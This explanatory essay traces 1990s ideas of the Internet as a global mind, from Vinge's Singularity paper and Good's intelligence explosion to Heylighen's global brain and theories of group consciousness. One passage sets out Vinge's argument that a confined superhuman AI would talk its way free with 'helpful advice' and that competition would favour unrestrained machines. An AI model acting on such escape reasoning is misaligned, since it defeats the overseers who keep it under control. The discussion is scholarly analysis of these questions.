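# The Internet as a global mind: proposals of the 1990s and their influence on theories of AI takeoff

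## What it meant to say the Internet could become a mind

The idea of the Internet as a global mind is that the world's networked computers, with or without the people who use them, could form an intelligence greater than any human's. Versions of the idea are older than the computer, but it took its modern shape in the 1990s, as the Internet spread from universities and laboratories into offices and homes. A science-fiction writer, a group of researchers in Brussels, a New York software company and the members of a few mailing lists all worked on it. They disagreed about what would do the thinking, and they often left it vague.

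The claim that the Internet could become a mind was vague. *Technological Singularity* (1993), by the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, lists ways technology might produce superhuman intelligence, including that "Large computer networks and their associated users may 'wake up'". This could mean that the users are part of the mind, which would then be a crowd of people with good equipment. It could mean that the equipment itself wakes up without anyone planning it. It could also mean that networks are a good place to run artificial intelligence. It helps to consider these readings separately, because evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

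### Three claims

The hardware claim is that the network supplies the machinery for an AI. For example, a company might write a program that can reason, find that no single computer is big enough for it, and spread it over ten thousand office machines that sit idle at night. The network takes the place of one enormous computer, but somebody still has to write the program. Strong evidence for the claim would be a working program of this kind that performs better with the extra machines. The total number of processors in the world is much weaker evidence, because some kinds of work are harder to divide among machines than others. Ten thousand computers can try ten thousand cipher keys at once, but if each step of a task needs the result of the step before, they spend most of their time waiting for messages.

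The collective claim is that the network and its users together are a mind. For example, a programmer describes a fault to an online discussion group one evening, someone in Finland recognises half of the problem, someone in Australia supplies the other half, and by morning the group has an answer that no member had the day before. A fair test would set problems in advance and compare the connected group with its best member, and with the same people working unconnected. Passing this test would show that the group is clever, but being a mind seems to require something like goals or decisions that belong to the whole group.

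Advocates seldom said how strong a claim they were making. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Free University of Brussels (cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies), defines the global brain as the intelligent network formed by all people together with their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. But in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, Heylighen (2002) also allows that society has a kind of collective mind without any information technology, because ideas change and improve as they pass from person to person. In that broad sense, even a medieval guild had a collective mind. Heylighen argues that the network mainly adds speed, so that ideas that once took decades to develop can spread and evolve in hours.

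The awakening claim is that the Internet becomes a mind without anyone planning it. If the machines that direct Internet traffic began to move data in a pattern that served some purpose and survived attempts to stop it, that would be evidence for the claim, provided that no operator had chosen the purpose and no program contained it. Engineers would first have to rule out a bug, a virus and a prankster. These conditions are strict because unplanned behaviour can spread across the network without involving thought, as it does when one machine's crash causes others to crash.

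In an 1841 story that Heylighen later found, Edgar Allan Poe imagined the Earth as one vast sentient being that is no more aware of us than we are of the microbes in our brains. Perhaps the parts of a planetary mind would be just as unaware of it. That would explain why nobody has noticed one, but it would also mean that no observation could support the claim that one exists.

### The network between 1990 and 1999

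At the start of the 1990s, the network that might become a mind was small. Mark Lottor, at SRI International, a research institute in California, wrote a program that searched the Internet's directory of names and counted hosts, meaning names with a numerical network address attached. *Internet Growth (1981-1991)* (Lottor, 1992) reports 313,000 hosts in October 1990 and 727,000 in January 1992, and treats both figures as minimums because some sites blocked the program from reading their lists. By the end of 1999, the successor survey had counted 72.4 million (Computerworld, 2000). The earliest and latest counts aren't fully comparable. According to ISC's *About the Internet Domain Survey*, the surveyors could read the lists of only three quarters of domains by July 1997, and in January 1998 they switched to a method that counted something slightly different. Still, the network grew more than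 two-hundredfold in nine years.

The number of hosts that replied to a test message matters more for the hardware claim than the better-known total. The survey's operators "pinged" a sample of the hosts, sending each a short message to check whether a machine was there. Of the 9.5 million hosts listed in January 1996, an estimated 1.7 million would have replied, according to the raw data in *Internet Growth*, a page kept at MIT. Anyone who wanted to run an AI on the Internet that winter therefore had fewer than a fifth of the listed computers to work with, nearly all of them owned by other people.

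When writers of the 1990s spoke of the Internet as humanity's nervous system, few people were connected to it. The World Bank's *Internet users for the World* (2024) puts users at 0.05% of the world's population in 1990, 0.68% in 1995 and 4.63% in 1999. Users were also unevenly spread. In 2000 almost half of Americans were online, compared with 1% of people in South Asia and in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Our World in Data's *The Internet's history has just begun* (2018).

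Much of what people did on the Internet was talk. USENET was a worldwide collection of discussion groups, sorted by topic, in which each participating computer passed new messages on to its neighbours until every site had a copy. Its traffic rose from about 10,000 messages a day in 1991 to more than 131,000 in 1995, according to the engineer Robert Zakon's chronology, *Hobbes' Internet Timeline v3.3*. Mailing lists e-mailed whatever one subscriber wrote to all the others, and much of the argument about a thinking Internet took place on them. The telephone had joined one person to one other and broadcasting had joined one to many, but the Internet joined many to many, as Heylighen's *Towards a Global Brain* (1997) points out. It is easy to see why the comparison with nerve cells came so readily.

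The British scientist Tim Berners-Lee launched the World Wide Web in 1991. It combined a simple format for documents with a universal system of addresses, so that a page on one computer could link to a page on any other. The *Web Growth Summary*, another MIT page, lists 130 Web sites in June 1993, 10,022 in December 1994 and 100,000 in January 1996, a round figure that may be an estimate. Finding anything was hard because search engines of the time matched words. In Heylighen's example, a query for "pet" and "disease" could miss a page about illness in animals. The Web worked poorly as an associative memory, and the Brussels researchers spent the middle of the decade trying to make it learn better links from its users.

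### Society as an organism, a library and a consciousness

People thought of society as a living thing before the Internet existed. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) divides the history of the global brain idea into three strands: organicists see society as an organism, encyclopedists want to bring all knowledge within everyone's reach, and emergentists expect a new level of consciousness. Heylighen is an advocate as well as a historian, but he is fairly critical of his own side.

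The philosopher Herbert Spencer, the leading nineteenth-century proponent of comparing societies to organisms, argued that a society, like an animal, grows, becomes more complex as it grows, develops parts that depend on one another, and outlives the units it is made of. He did not extend the comparison to the mind, because an animal's consciousness is concentrated in one small part of it, whereas a society's is spread through all its members, which he considered a fundamental difference. The biologist Gregory Stock revived the comparison in *Metaman* (1993), a book for general readers. The title is his name for humanity and its technology regarded as a single organism, and the book likens the growth of railways and communication lines to that of arteries and nerves. Heylighen's tables from 1997 pair the army and police with the immune system, libraries with memory, and "government, market,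 voters" with the higher functions of the brain.

With a little ingenuity, one can fill in such a table for almost any large organisation. But the table can't show that the paired items work in the same way, which is the point in doubt for the collective claim. The analogy also has an unpleasant political history. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa calmed the rebellious plebeians by telling them that hands should not revolt against the other organs. Heylighen concedes that the organicist view overlooks conflict and so tends to favour whoever is already in charge.

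Encyclopedists had a more practical aim. In 1935 Paul Otlet, the Belgian founder of documentation science, imagined that anyone could call up any passage of recorded knowledge on a personal screen from an armchair. H. G. Wells's *World Brain* (1938) proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, continually indexed and corrected by a large staff, as "a complete planetary memory" open to every individual. Wells hoped it would give people a common understanding and so lead to peace. Despite the book's title, the encyclopaedia would serve only as a memory, and its readers would do the thinking. Heylighen similarly judges that Wikipedia comes close to what Otlet and Wells wanted but remains far from an active, autonomous global brain.

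The most ambitious strand goes back to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest. Teilhard held that complexity and consciousness rise together as connections multiply, and so placed the human brain at the top of the biological scale. The next step was the noosphere, a layer of thought and communication surrounding the Earth as the biosphere does, in which humanity would reach a spiritual union. The Vatican suppressed these writings, and the main ones appeared only after Teilhard's death in 1955. In 1982 Peter Russell, a British physicist interested in Eastern religion, updated the idea in a book published as *The Awakening Earth* and also known as *The Global Brain*, a phrase Russell coined.

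Russell, and later the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress, supported the idea by comparing the brain's ten billion or so neurons with the roughly ten billion people who would soon live on Earth. They argued that complex systems tend to jump to a new level of organisation when they have enough parts in close enough contact. Heylighen answers that the accepted figure for the brain is nearer a hundred billion, and that the argument in any case leaves out how and why the new level would appear. The second objection seems more serious. The liver also has billions of cells in constant contact, but nobody believes it thinks, so what the cells do and how they are connected must matter at least as much as their number.

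In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), whose title is a tribute to Teilhard, the computer scientist Valentin Turchin describes evolution as a series of "metasystem transitions", in which separate systems come under a new level of control and become parts of something larger, as single cells did when they formed animals. Turchin predicted that people would make the same transition through direct links between their nervous systems. But biologists who study such transitions find them rare, because the group needs a way to stop free riders, who benefit from cooperation but contribute nothing. Heylighen accepts this, and in 1997 compared human society to slime moulds and sponges, whose cells can live together or alone.

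Nearly all of this history concerns the collective claim. Teilhard and Russell come closest to the awakening claim because they expect consciousness to appear once the connections are dense enough, though they still treat people as the nerve cells. Nothing in this history anticipates the hardware claim. In 2002 Heylighen thought that Mayer-Kress and the French systems theorist Joël de Rosnay may have been the first to connect the global brain with the Internet, citing a 1995 paper and a book of 2000. Vinge's line about networks and their users is earlier than both, so they could be first only in using the phrase "global brain".

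### Von Neumann's singularity and Good's explosion

The older tradition mostly lacks the idea of a runaway intelligence, one that makes itself more intelligent faster and faster. That idea came from mathematicians who worked with early computers.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalls a conversation with von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as we know them. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, so the metaphor suggests a point where extrapolation fails. Ulam's single sentence on the matter doesn't mention thinking machines. Vinge noticed this and took von Neumann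 to mean ordinary progress.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He also responds to a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to build its successor for fear of losing its job, pointing out that the machine could improve itself bit by bit instead.

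Good's argument depends largely on his definition, under which the machine is superior at everything from the outset. It also depends on how long each redesign takes compared with the last, which Good doesn't discuss. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole endless series fits into four years. If each redesign takes twice as long as the last, because the easy improvements are made first, progress continues without an explosion. Good was more certain that the explosion would happen than that it would be beneficial. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and that its value to the world would be immense, "although the sign is uncertain".

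Good pictured a single machine in one place. It would probably need a huge number of parts working at once, perhaps artificial neurons joined by tiny radio transmitters whose range was short compared with the size of the machine. Until somebody built it, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers in very close partnership. The proposals of the 1990s extended both ideas to the whole planet, but Good's argument applies differently to each. An AI that runs on the network might rewrite its own program, so the argument would apply to it more or less unchanged. A mind made largely of people can improve its software and its connections, but the people, who are its most intelligent components, still take twenty years to grow up.

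### How the idea reached the public

Few people outside the field had read Good or Turchin, but many more read Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, a San Francisco magazine about the new digital culture. Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994) argued that machines and economies were coming to behave like living things, with no one in command, and took the beehive as its model. Its best-known scene is a conference in Las Vegas where the graphics researcher Loren Carpenter gave an audience of about five thousand people paddles coloured red on one side and green on the other. A computer read the colours and used them to steer the bats in a game of *Pong*, and the crowd played well without a leader. The game showed that many people can act as one player, but it did not show that the crowd was cleverer than its members, since even a child can play *Pong* alone.

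In June 1995 *Wired* ran Jennifer Cobb Kreisberg's article "A Globe, Clothing Itself with a Brain", which presented Teilhard as having foreseen the Net half a century early. *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), by the historian George Dyson, takes its title from a letter that the novelist Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. Dyson traced the idea of a collective artificial being from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* to modern data networks, and suggested that intelligence might evolve among linked machines without a designer, in a form we might not recognise. Of the three, Dyson comes closest to the awakening claim.

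Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, media theorists at the University of Westminster in London, wrote a sharp contemporary attack on this way of talking. "The Californian Ideology" (1995) describes the outlook of *Wired* and its circle as a combination of hippie counterculture and free-market economics, whose adherents trusted technology to set everyone free and said little about those it left out. Barbrook and Cameron pointed out that American taxpayers had paid for much of the Internet, largely through the defence budget, and that academics and hobbyists had built a good deal of the rest, so it had not grown up by itself.

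Barbrook and Cameron are right about the history, and it weakens any version of the global mind that treats the network as a natural growth beyond anyone's control. It also weakens the talk of "humanity" thinking together, at a time when one person in 150 was online. But it doesn't refute the three claims themselves. A network that the Pentagon paid for could still run an AI, or wake up. A collective mind drawn from one person in 150 would be unrepresentative, but Barbrook and Cameron gave no reason to think it impossible.

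## Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper on the Singularity

Vinge's remark about networks and their users takes up one line of a conference paper on a larger subject. Vinge (1993) presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute in March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge worked in the mathematics department at San Diego State University and had published science fiction since the 1960s. His web page, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

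Vinge narrowed von Neumann's term "singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which old models of the world would stop working. He compared this change to the earlier one from animal to human intelligence. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because solutions have to be tried in the world itself. People can simulate solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would be as different from us as we are from other animals. They could also create more intelligent minds, each in less time than the last, which is the process Good called an intelligence explosion.

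### Four routes and one hardware trend

Vinge lists four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might wake up together with their users. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge sees the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since if one fails, the others remain open.

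That reasoning is weaker than it looks, because the routes could fail together. Vinge says that the first three depend largely on improvements in computer hardware, so disappointing progress there could block all three. According to a comment in a later reprint of Vinge's paper, the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly. By comparison, if each route had an independent, even chance of failing, all four would fail only one time in sixteen.

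Vinge's dates come from the same trend. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge gave almost the same range, writing that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years.

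Two minorities at the workshop disagreed. One thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. The other suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the brain could be ten billion times more powerful than those computers. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, closing that gap would take about fifty years. But Vinge expected that if the gap was that large, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, because chips would become too complicated for people to design without help from cleverer machines, and nothing would ever "wake up".

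All of these figures concern hardware. Vinge admits that the software will probably need many false starts, so self-aware machines will arrive only after computers are substantially more powerful than brains. He doesn't say how long this delay might be, and it is hard to see how it fits into a window that closes two years before the latest date for parity. The network route doesn't depend on machines matching the brain, because its most intelligent parts are people. It needs better connections and software to join them.

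### Why Vinge thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argues that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the next advance only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

Vinge's argument about competition is strongest where each step brings an immediate benefit and looks harmless. The growth of the network fits this description well, since nobody installing a faster line thinks of it as part of a successor to humanity. The argument is weaker for a last step that everyone recognises and fears, because competitors gain no advantage from an advance that destroys them. They would take that step only if they doubted the danger or expected their rivals to cheat on an agreement to stop.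 Inspections might deal with the cheating, but Vinge considers only laws and customs.

He also doubts that anyone could build such a mind and keep it confined. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed restraining superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to plan for every half-minute the masters experienced, and would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. He argues that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and that competition would favour versions without them. Neither kind of confinement makes much sense for a network of users, because most of its parts are people who are not confined.

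### The Internet as a "combination human/machine tool"

The second half of the paper is about intelligence amplification, or IA, which means raising human intelligence through computers, interfaces and networks. Vinge argues that every improvement in our ability to find and communicate information is in some sense an increase in intelligence, though most of the people making these improvements don't recognise this. He thought that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He expected IA to be much easier than AI because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans.

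Vinge then lists seven projects. Some pair one person with a machine, such as letting human–computer teams into chess tournaments or designing decision software that both gives its user guidance and takes it. Another would use office networks to make teams more effective than their members, treating the group as a "combination organism" with its own rules of order. The last project concerns the Internet, which Vinge calls a "combination human/machine tool". He says that progress is fastest there and that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

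This is the collective claim, with people doing most of the thinking. But "tool" is a strange word for it, because Vinge insists earlier in the paper that Good's ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits. In his list of four routes, too, the network and its users become an entity. The tool therefore has to acquire purposes of its own at some point, and Vinge never describes how.

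One of Vinge's three pieces of support is the "very anarchy" of the Internet's development, which he takes as a sign of its potential. That anarchy shows the network could grow without a plan, but not that its parts could work together, as thinking requires. Vinge also compares the Internet to the biologist Lynn Margulis's picture of the biosphere as a data processor, but running a million times faster and with millions of intelligent agents. The comparison is suggestive, but he doesn't say what the network computes.

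The USENET example is the most concrete of the three. Vinge thought that the computer systems of the day "would break under the weight of their own complexity" without the edge that the USENET "group mind" gave to system administrators and support staff. He gives no figures and no comparison with administrators who had to rely on manuals, colleagues and the manufacturer's telephone line. USENET plausibly helped, because an administrator with a baffling fault could describe it to thousands of others, and often one of them had seen it recently.

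Even if Vinge was right that computer systems would have failed without USENET, that wouldn't make USENET a mind, since those systems would also have failed without electricity. USENET mostly helped administrators by bringing their questions to people who knew the answers, which made the group more knowledgeable than any one member. The cases where members pieced an answer together are better evidence for a group mind, but solving a printer problem takes far less than superhuman intelligence.

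Readers' time also limited how far the method could grow. At ten seconds a message, one person would have needed fifteen days to read a single day of USENET's 1995 traffic. Faster computers and better connections would not give readers more time. Further progress would require software to decide who should see what, so more and more of the intelligence would lie in the machines.

In the revised version, published in *Whole Earth Review* that winter, Vinge still says that the Internet is progressing fastest and that people underestimate it. He leaves out the USENET sentence and the claim that the Internet may lead to the Singularity before anything else does. He may have changed his mind, or he may have needed the space, since he also trimmed many other asides for the magazine. He discussed the likelihood of the different routes again in September 1998, during a debate on the Extropians mailing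 list.

### Devices that seem to waken

In an earlier passage, Vinge imagines how the Singularity would look as it arrived. It would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who would protest that all their previous models were "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. If networking had by then spread into "ubiquitous embedded systems" (small processors inside everyday objects), "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened".

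This passage doesn't mention users and has nothing to do with IA. Since the preceding sentences mention researchers, it probably describes an AI that wakes up in a laboratory and whose effects quickly appear in every connected device. That would be the hardware claim as seen by a bystander. But the passage could also mean that the devices wake up by themselves, which is the awakening claim. Vinge listed this as a separate scenario in later lists, but in 1993 he gave no mechanism or evidence for it, and he claimed very little by writing "may seem".

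### Fast minds and merged minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind running much faster, while a strongly superhuman mind would be a better kind of mind altogether. He imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to a single human insight. The result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first. Most speculation assumed weak superhumanity, but Vinge thought the strong kind was the better guide to life after the Singularity.

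USENET fits neither description. A discussion group thinks no faster than the people in it, though it gains from their number and variety. The group would need much closer connections between its members to become strongly superhuman. Vinge expects strongly superhuman beings to communicate at variable bandwidths (amounts of information per second), including some far higher than those of speech or writing. They could copy and merge pieces of the self, and a self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem.

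Limited bandwidth may be what keeps minds separate. Two people in conversation exchange far less information through words than each brain exchanges internally. If the link between them could carry that much, it would be hard to say where one person stopped and the other began. Vinge suggests that there may be rules for distinguishing self from others by the bandwidth of the connection.

In 1993 the links between people and computers carried very little data. A typist working at sixty words a minute produces about 50 bits per second. Vinge thought a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, twenty thousand times as much, but he warned that it would require a huge web of electrodes placed very precisely. He also thought that inserting a grid of receivers into an adult brain wouldn't work, and proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around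 the connection. The strong version of the network route therefore depends on both brain surgery and the Internet.

Vinge had already worked out some of this in fiction. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) features dog-like aliens called Tines, who are not very bright individually. Four or more together form a pack that thinks as one person, its members joined by a constant exchange of high-pitched sound. When a member dies or a new one joins, the person changes, and packs that come too close to each other lose their separate selves in the noise. The Tines are in effect the rewired dog, because they become a person through fast enough connections to each other, and a single Tine could not become one just by thinking faster.

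The same novel has a galactic version of USENET, known as the "Net of a Million Lies". Its discussion groups spread the rumour that humans are agents of a hostile superintelligence, and a fleet sets out to destroy human worlds. Vinge had therefore depicted a group mind reaching a disastrous conclusion a year before he praised the one on USENET.

*True Names* (1981) is closer to the hardware claim. Its heroes are hackers who meet in a shared virtual world. To fight an enemy called the Mailman, two of them take over so much of the world's computing power that they briefly become superhuman, which is a form of intelligence amplification. The Mailman sends only written messages, after long delays. It turns out to be a program that a government project left running on the network, where it has grown by itself but still thinks too slowly for conversation. The 1993 paper cites the story when it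 mentions, as a far-fetched possibility, an AI that runs slowly on inadequate hardware.

Vinge's stories gave him a set of mechanisms, often more specific than those in the paper, though fiction isn't evidence that any of this can happen. The stories also gave him an audience. Stewart Brand's introduction to Vinge's article in *Whole Earth Review* says that people often name *True Names*, along with John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* and William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, as an inspiration to the pioneers of the online world. *A Fire Upon the Deep* won a Hugo, science fiction's top prize, in 1993.

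### Vinge's doubts about safety

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be safer because people could take part in the change. By the end of his discussion, he was sure only that it might give us more options. A reader of the draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans have millions of years of evolved competitiveness, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one based on "fang and talon".

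Vinge writes that even the egalitarian version, in which everybody has the technology and the Internet "wakes up along with all mankind", can look like a nightmare. He cites Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which a single group mind has absorbed the population of Earth, leaving no separate people to form an elite. This is another remark that Vinge left out of the magazine version.

The nightmare follows fairly directly from Vinge's account of strong superhumanity, in which the merging that makes a group more than human also dissolves its members as individuals. Vinge recognises that his best case has begun to resemble his worst. He answers that the new era won't fit our ideas of good and evil, because those ideas assume isolated minds joined by low-bandwidth links. That may be true of the beings who live in it, but the people who must decide whether to join are still isolated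 minds, and it isn't clear why they should set aside their own ideas of good and evil.

### Intelligent or conscious?

Vinge uses "wake up" to mean both becoming intelligent and becoming conscious. His first route to the Singularity is through computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, as though these were separate achievements. Elsewhere, he describes a world in which nothing wakes up as one without an intellectual runaway. The Singularity requires only intelligence, since a network that designed better computers than any engineer could would set off the runaway even if it felt nothing. Consciousness matters for other questions, such as whether it would be wrong to switch the network off.

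The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has made the most direct case that a group of people could be conscious. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) starts from materialism, the view that people are conscious because their matter has the right kind of organisation. It then describes two imaginary alien species. The "supersquids" of Sirius have brains spread across a thousand detachable tentacles, which stay in contact by light signals while they hunt in different parts of the sea. The "antheads" of Antares look like woolly mammoths and converse very well, but have ten million insects where we have neurons. They greatly appreciate Shakespeare, although no single insect understands anything about him.

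Most materialists would accept that these creatures are conscious, since they behave much as we do. If so, a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and its parts can be animals. Most materialists also think that rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require great intelligence. Schwitzgebel argues that the United States is then conscious too, since it pursues goals, responds to threats, counts its own population and states its positions to other countries.

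The United States also exchanges a great deal of information internally. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, for a total of 10¹⁴. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. Most of what they see is the work of other people, and if only one part in 300 of that stimulation counts as communication, the total is again 10¹⁴. The estimate is very rough, because the one in 300 is a guess that happens to make the totals match. Schwitzgebel says the information must also serve coordinated, goal-directed behaviour, so a huge computer download wouldn't be conscious.

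This condition makes the Internet a poorer candidate than the United States. Its users exchange plenty of information, but they have no government, army or agreed positions. Schwitzgebel suggests that humanity as a whole may also do too little as a unit to qualify. A worldwide network would have to start acting as a unit, as a country does, before it "wakes up along with all mankind."

Several philosophers sent objections. Fred Dretske held that a conscious being's representations must be its own, whereas a nation's depend on the minds of its citizens. Schwitzgebel replies that citizens are parts of the nation, as the insects are parts of an anthead. Daniel Dennett thought it unhelpful to call something conscious when it is built so differently from a person. Andy Clark had argued in print that consciousness requires fast, synchronised activity of a kind found only inside brains. Schwitzgebel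 answers that this would, for no good reason, deny consciousness to planet-sized aliens who think like us but more slowly.

David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, an objection that also applies to USENET. The abilities of the United States may come mostly from the abilities of its people, and only slightly from how they interact. An anthead run by two clever little people who sit in its hump and talk to each other would behave intelligently, but we might well deny that it contained a third mind. Schwitzgebel replies that the United States has hundreds of millions of members and a massive flow of information between them, and that much of a rabbit's thinking also goes on inside separate subsystems. This reply works better for a country than for a newsgroup, where an administrator's question and the two or three messages that settle it closely resemble the conversation in the hump.

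François Kammerer's *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) tries to block the conclusion with the principle that a group can't be conscious if its members are conscious and stand in a certain functional relation to the group as a whole. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, answers that the principle may not exclude all real groups, that it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members' heads, and that it looks ad hoc. The last objection seems fair. But he concedes that his argument may be less a proof about the United States than a challenge to materialists to find criteria that exclude it.

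### The verdict of integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) gives a very different answer. The neuroscientist's theory starts with features of experience, such as each experience being a single whole, and derives what a physical system must be like to have them. Its parts must affect one another in a way that doesn't reduce to the effects of separate pieces. To measure this, one divides the system where the division makes the least difference and calculates how much of its power over its own states is lost. If nothing is lost, the system as a whole isn't conscious.

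The theory also has an exclusion rule, under which only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious. Two people talking form a system, but each brain is far more integrated than the pair, so the pair doesn't form a third mind. The same reasoning rules out a conscious United States. It also rules out a conscious network of users, as Vinge proposed, as long as the links between people are weaker than those within each brain.

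Under IIT, whether the machines alone are conscious depends on their physical wiring, not on what they do. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes three small circuits that all count to eight and pass through matching states, although their parts are connected differently. No test of behaviour would distinguish them, but under IIT one could be more conscious than another. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, concluded that digital computers would experience "next to nothing", even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain.

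*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic computer designed to simulate a system of simple on/off units exactly. According to *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025), the original system had four units and the computer had 117, and the computer needed eight steps to reproduce each step of the original. The four units formed one integrated whole. The computer scored zero as a whole and broke up into 24 small systems, each with a very low score. When the researchers gave the computer a different system to simulate, the computer's causal structure stayed much the same.

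Marshall and colleagues argue that a larger computer of this design would break up in the same way, because all its activity must pass through a few bottlenecks. Nobody has done the calculation for the Internet, and an exact one would be infeasible. But it is reasonable to extend their conclusion to a network of such computers, since the cables between them are further bottlenecks. The conclusion applies only to conventional designs, in which a processor runs a stored program. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether chips modelled on nerve cells could be conscious.

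The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who works on IIT with Tononi, once seemed more open to the idea of a conscious Internet. In a message to a mailing list about the Web, Carvalho (2014) quotes a 2013 interview with *Wired* in which Koch says that "it feels like something to be the internet". In the same interview, Koch said that a comparison with the brain depended on how integrated the Internet was, since its computers aren't permanently connected and switch rapidly from one connection to another. Size matters little in IIT. The website Science 2.0 repeats an estimate that the world's computers contain 10¹⁸ transistors, a thousand times the number of synapses in a brain. But the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has more neurons than the cortex, and people can be conscious without it. IIT's explanation is that the cerebellum is divided into modules that interact little with one another.

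Schwitzgebel finds the exclusion rule hard to believe. Suppose a country held an election so large and elaborate that the electorate became slightly more integrated than a single brain. Under the rule, every voter would lose consciousness at once but go on talking and voting as before, and one extra postal ballot could be enough to cause this. The case is unlikely, but it shows that the theory makes people's consciousness depend on a comparison that nobody involved could notice.

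Others attack the measure itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that, by this measure, a simple circuit for correcting errors in data would be vastly more conscious than a human being if it were large enough. In a rebuttal that Aaronson published in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepted that a plain grid of simple parts could be conscious, which most readers will count against the theory. *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021) argues that the measure captures how effectively a network passes information around as a whole, and that IIT mistakes this for consciousness. If so, a score of zero for the Internet would describe its wiring and leave open whether it could feel anything.

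## The Brussels plan for a Web that learns, 1995–1996

Vinge never explained how a network would think. A Web page in 1995 was text with links, and nothing happened until a reader clicked. Heylighen and Johan Bollen, an experimental psychologist who worked with him in Brussels, planned pages that would learn from their readers, answer vague questions and eventually form new ideas. Their proposal was the most technical of the period, and they tested a small part of it on the public.

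Both men belonged to the Principia Cybernetica Project, which Turchin and the systems theorist Cliff Joslyn founded in 1989. The founders wanted many authors to write a complete philosophy together, based on evolution and cybernetics, as a web of linked texts. Heylighen sent detailed comments in reply to an announcement on a mailing list and became the third editor in 1990. According to the history on the project's website, the project began publishing on the Web in July 1993, from what turned out to be the first Web server in Belgium, and Bollen joined as a full-time researcher six months later.

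### Mayer-Kress and the threshold

Others were already comparing the Internet with a brain. Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995), in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, match the parts of the two one by one. A user at a workstation corresponds to the body of a nerve cell, the cables and satellite links to its fibres, and a packet of data to a signal between two cells. They count computers as processors alongside people, whereas in Russell's global brain computers only carried messages between people.

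They expect the sudden jump at a threshold that depends on the number of nodes, the number and type of connections, and the level of activity. They give no value for any of these, so no measurement could show that the network had reached the threshold without developing a mind. In a footnote, they extrapolate the growth of the Internet to put everyone on Earth online by 2001, but fewer than one person in twenty was online in 1999.

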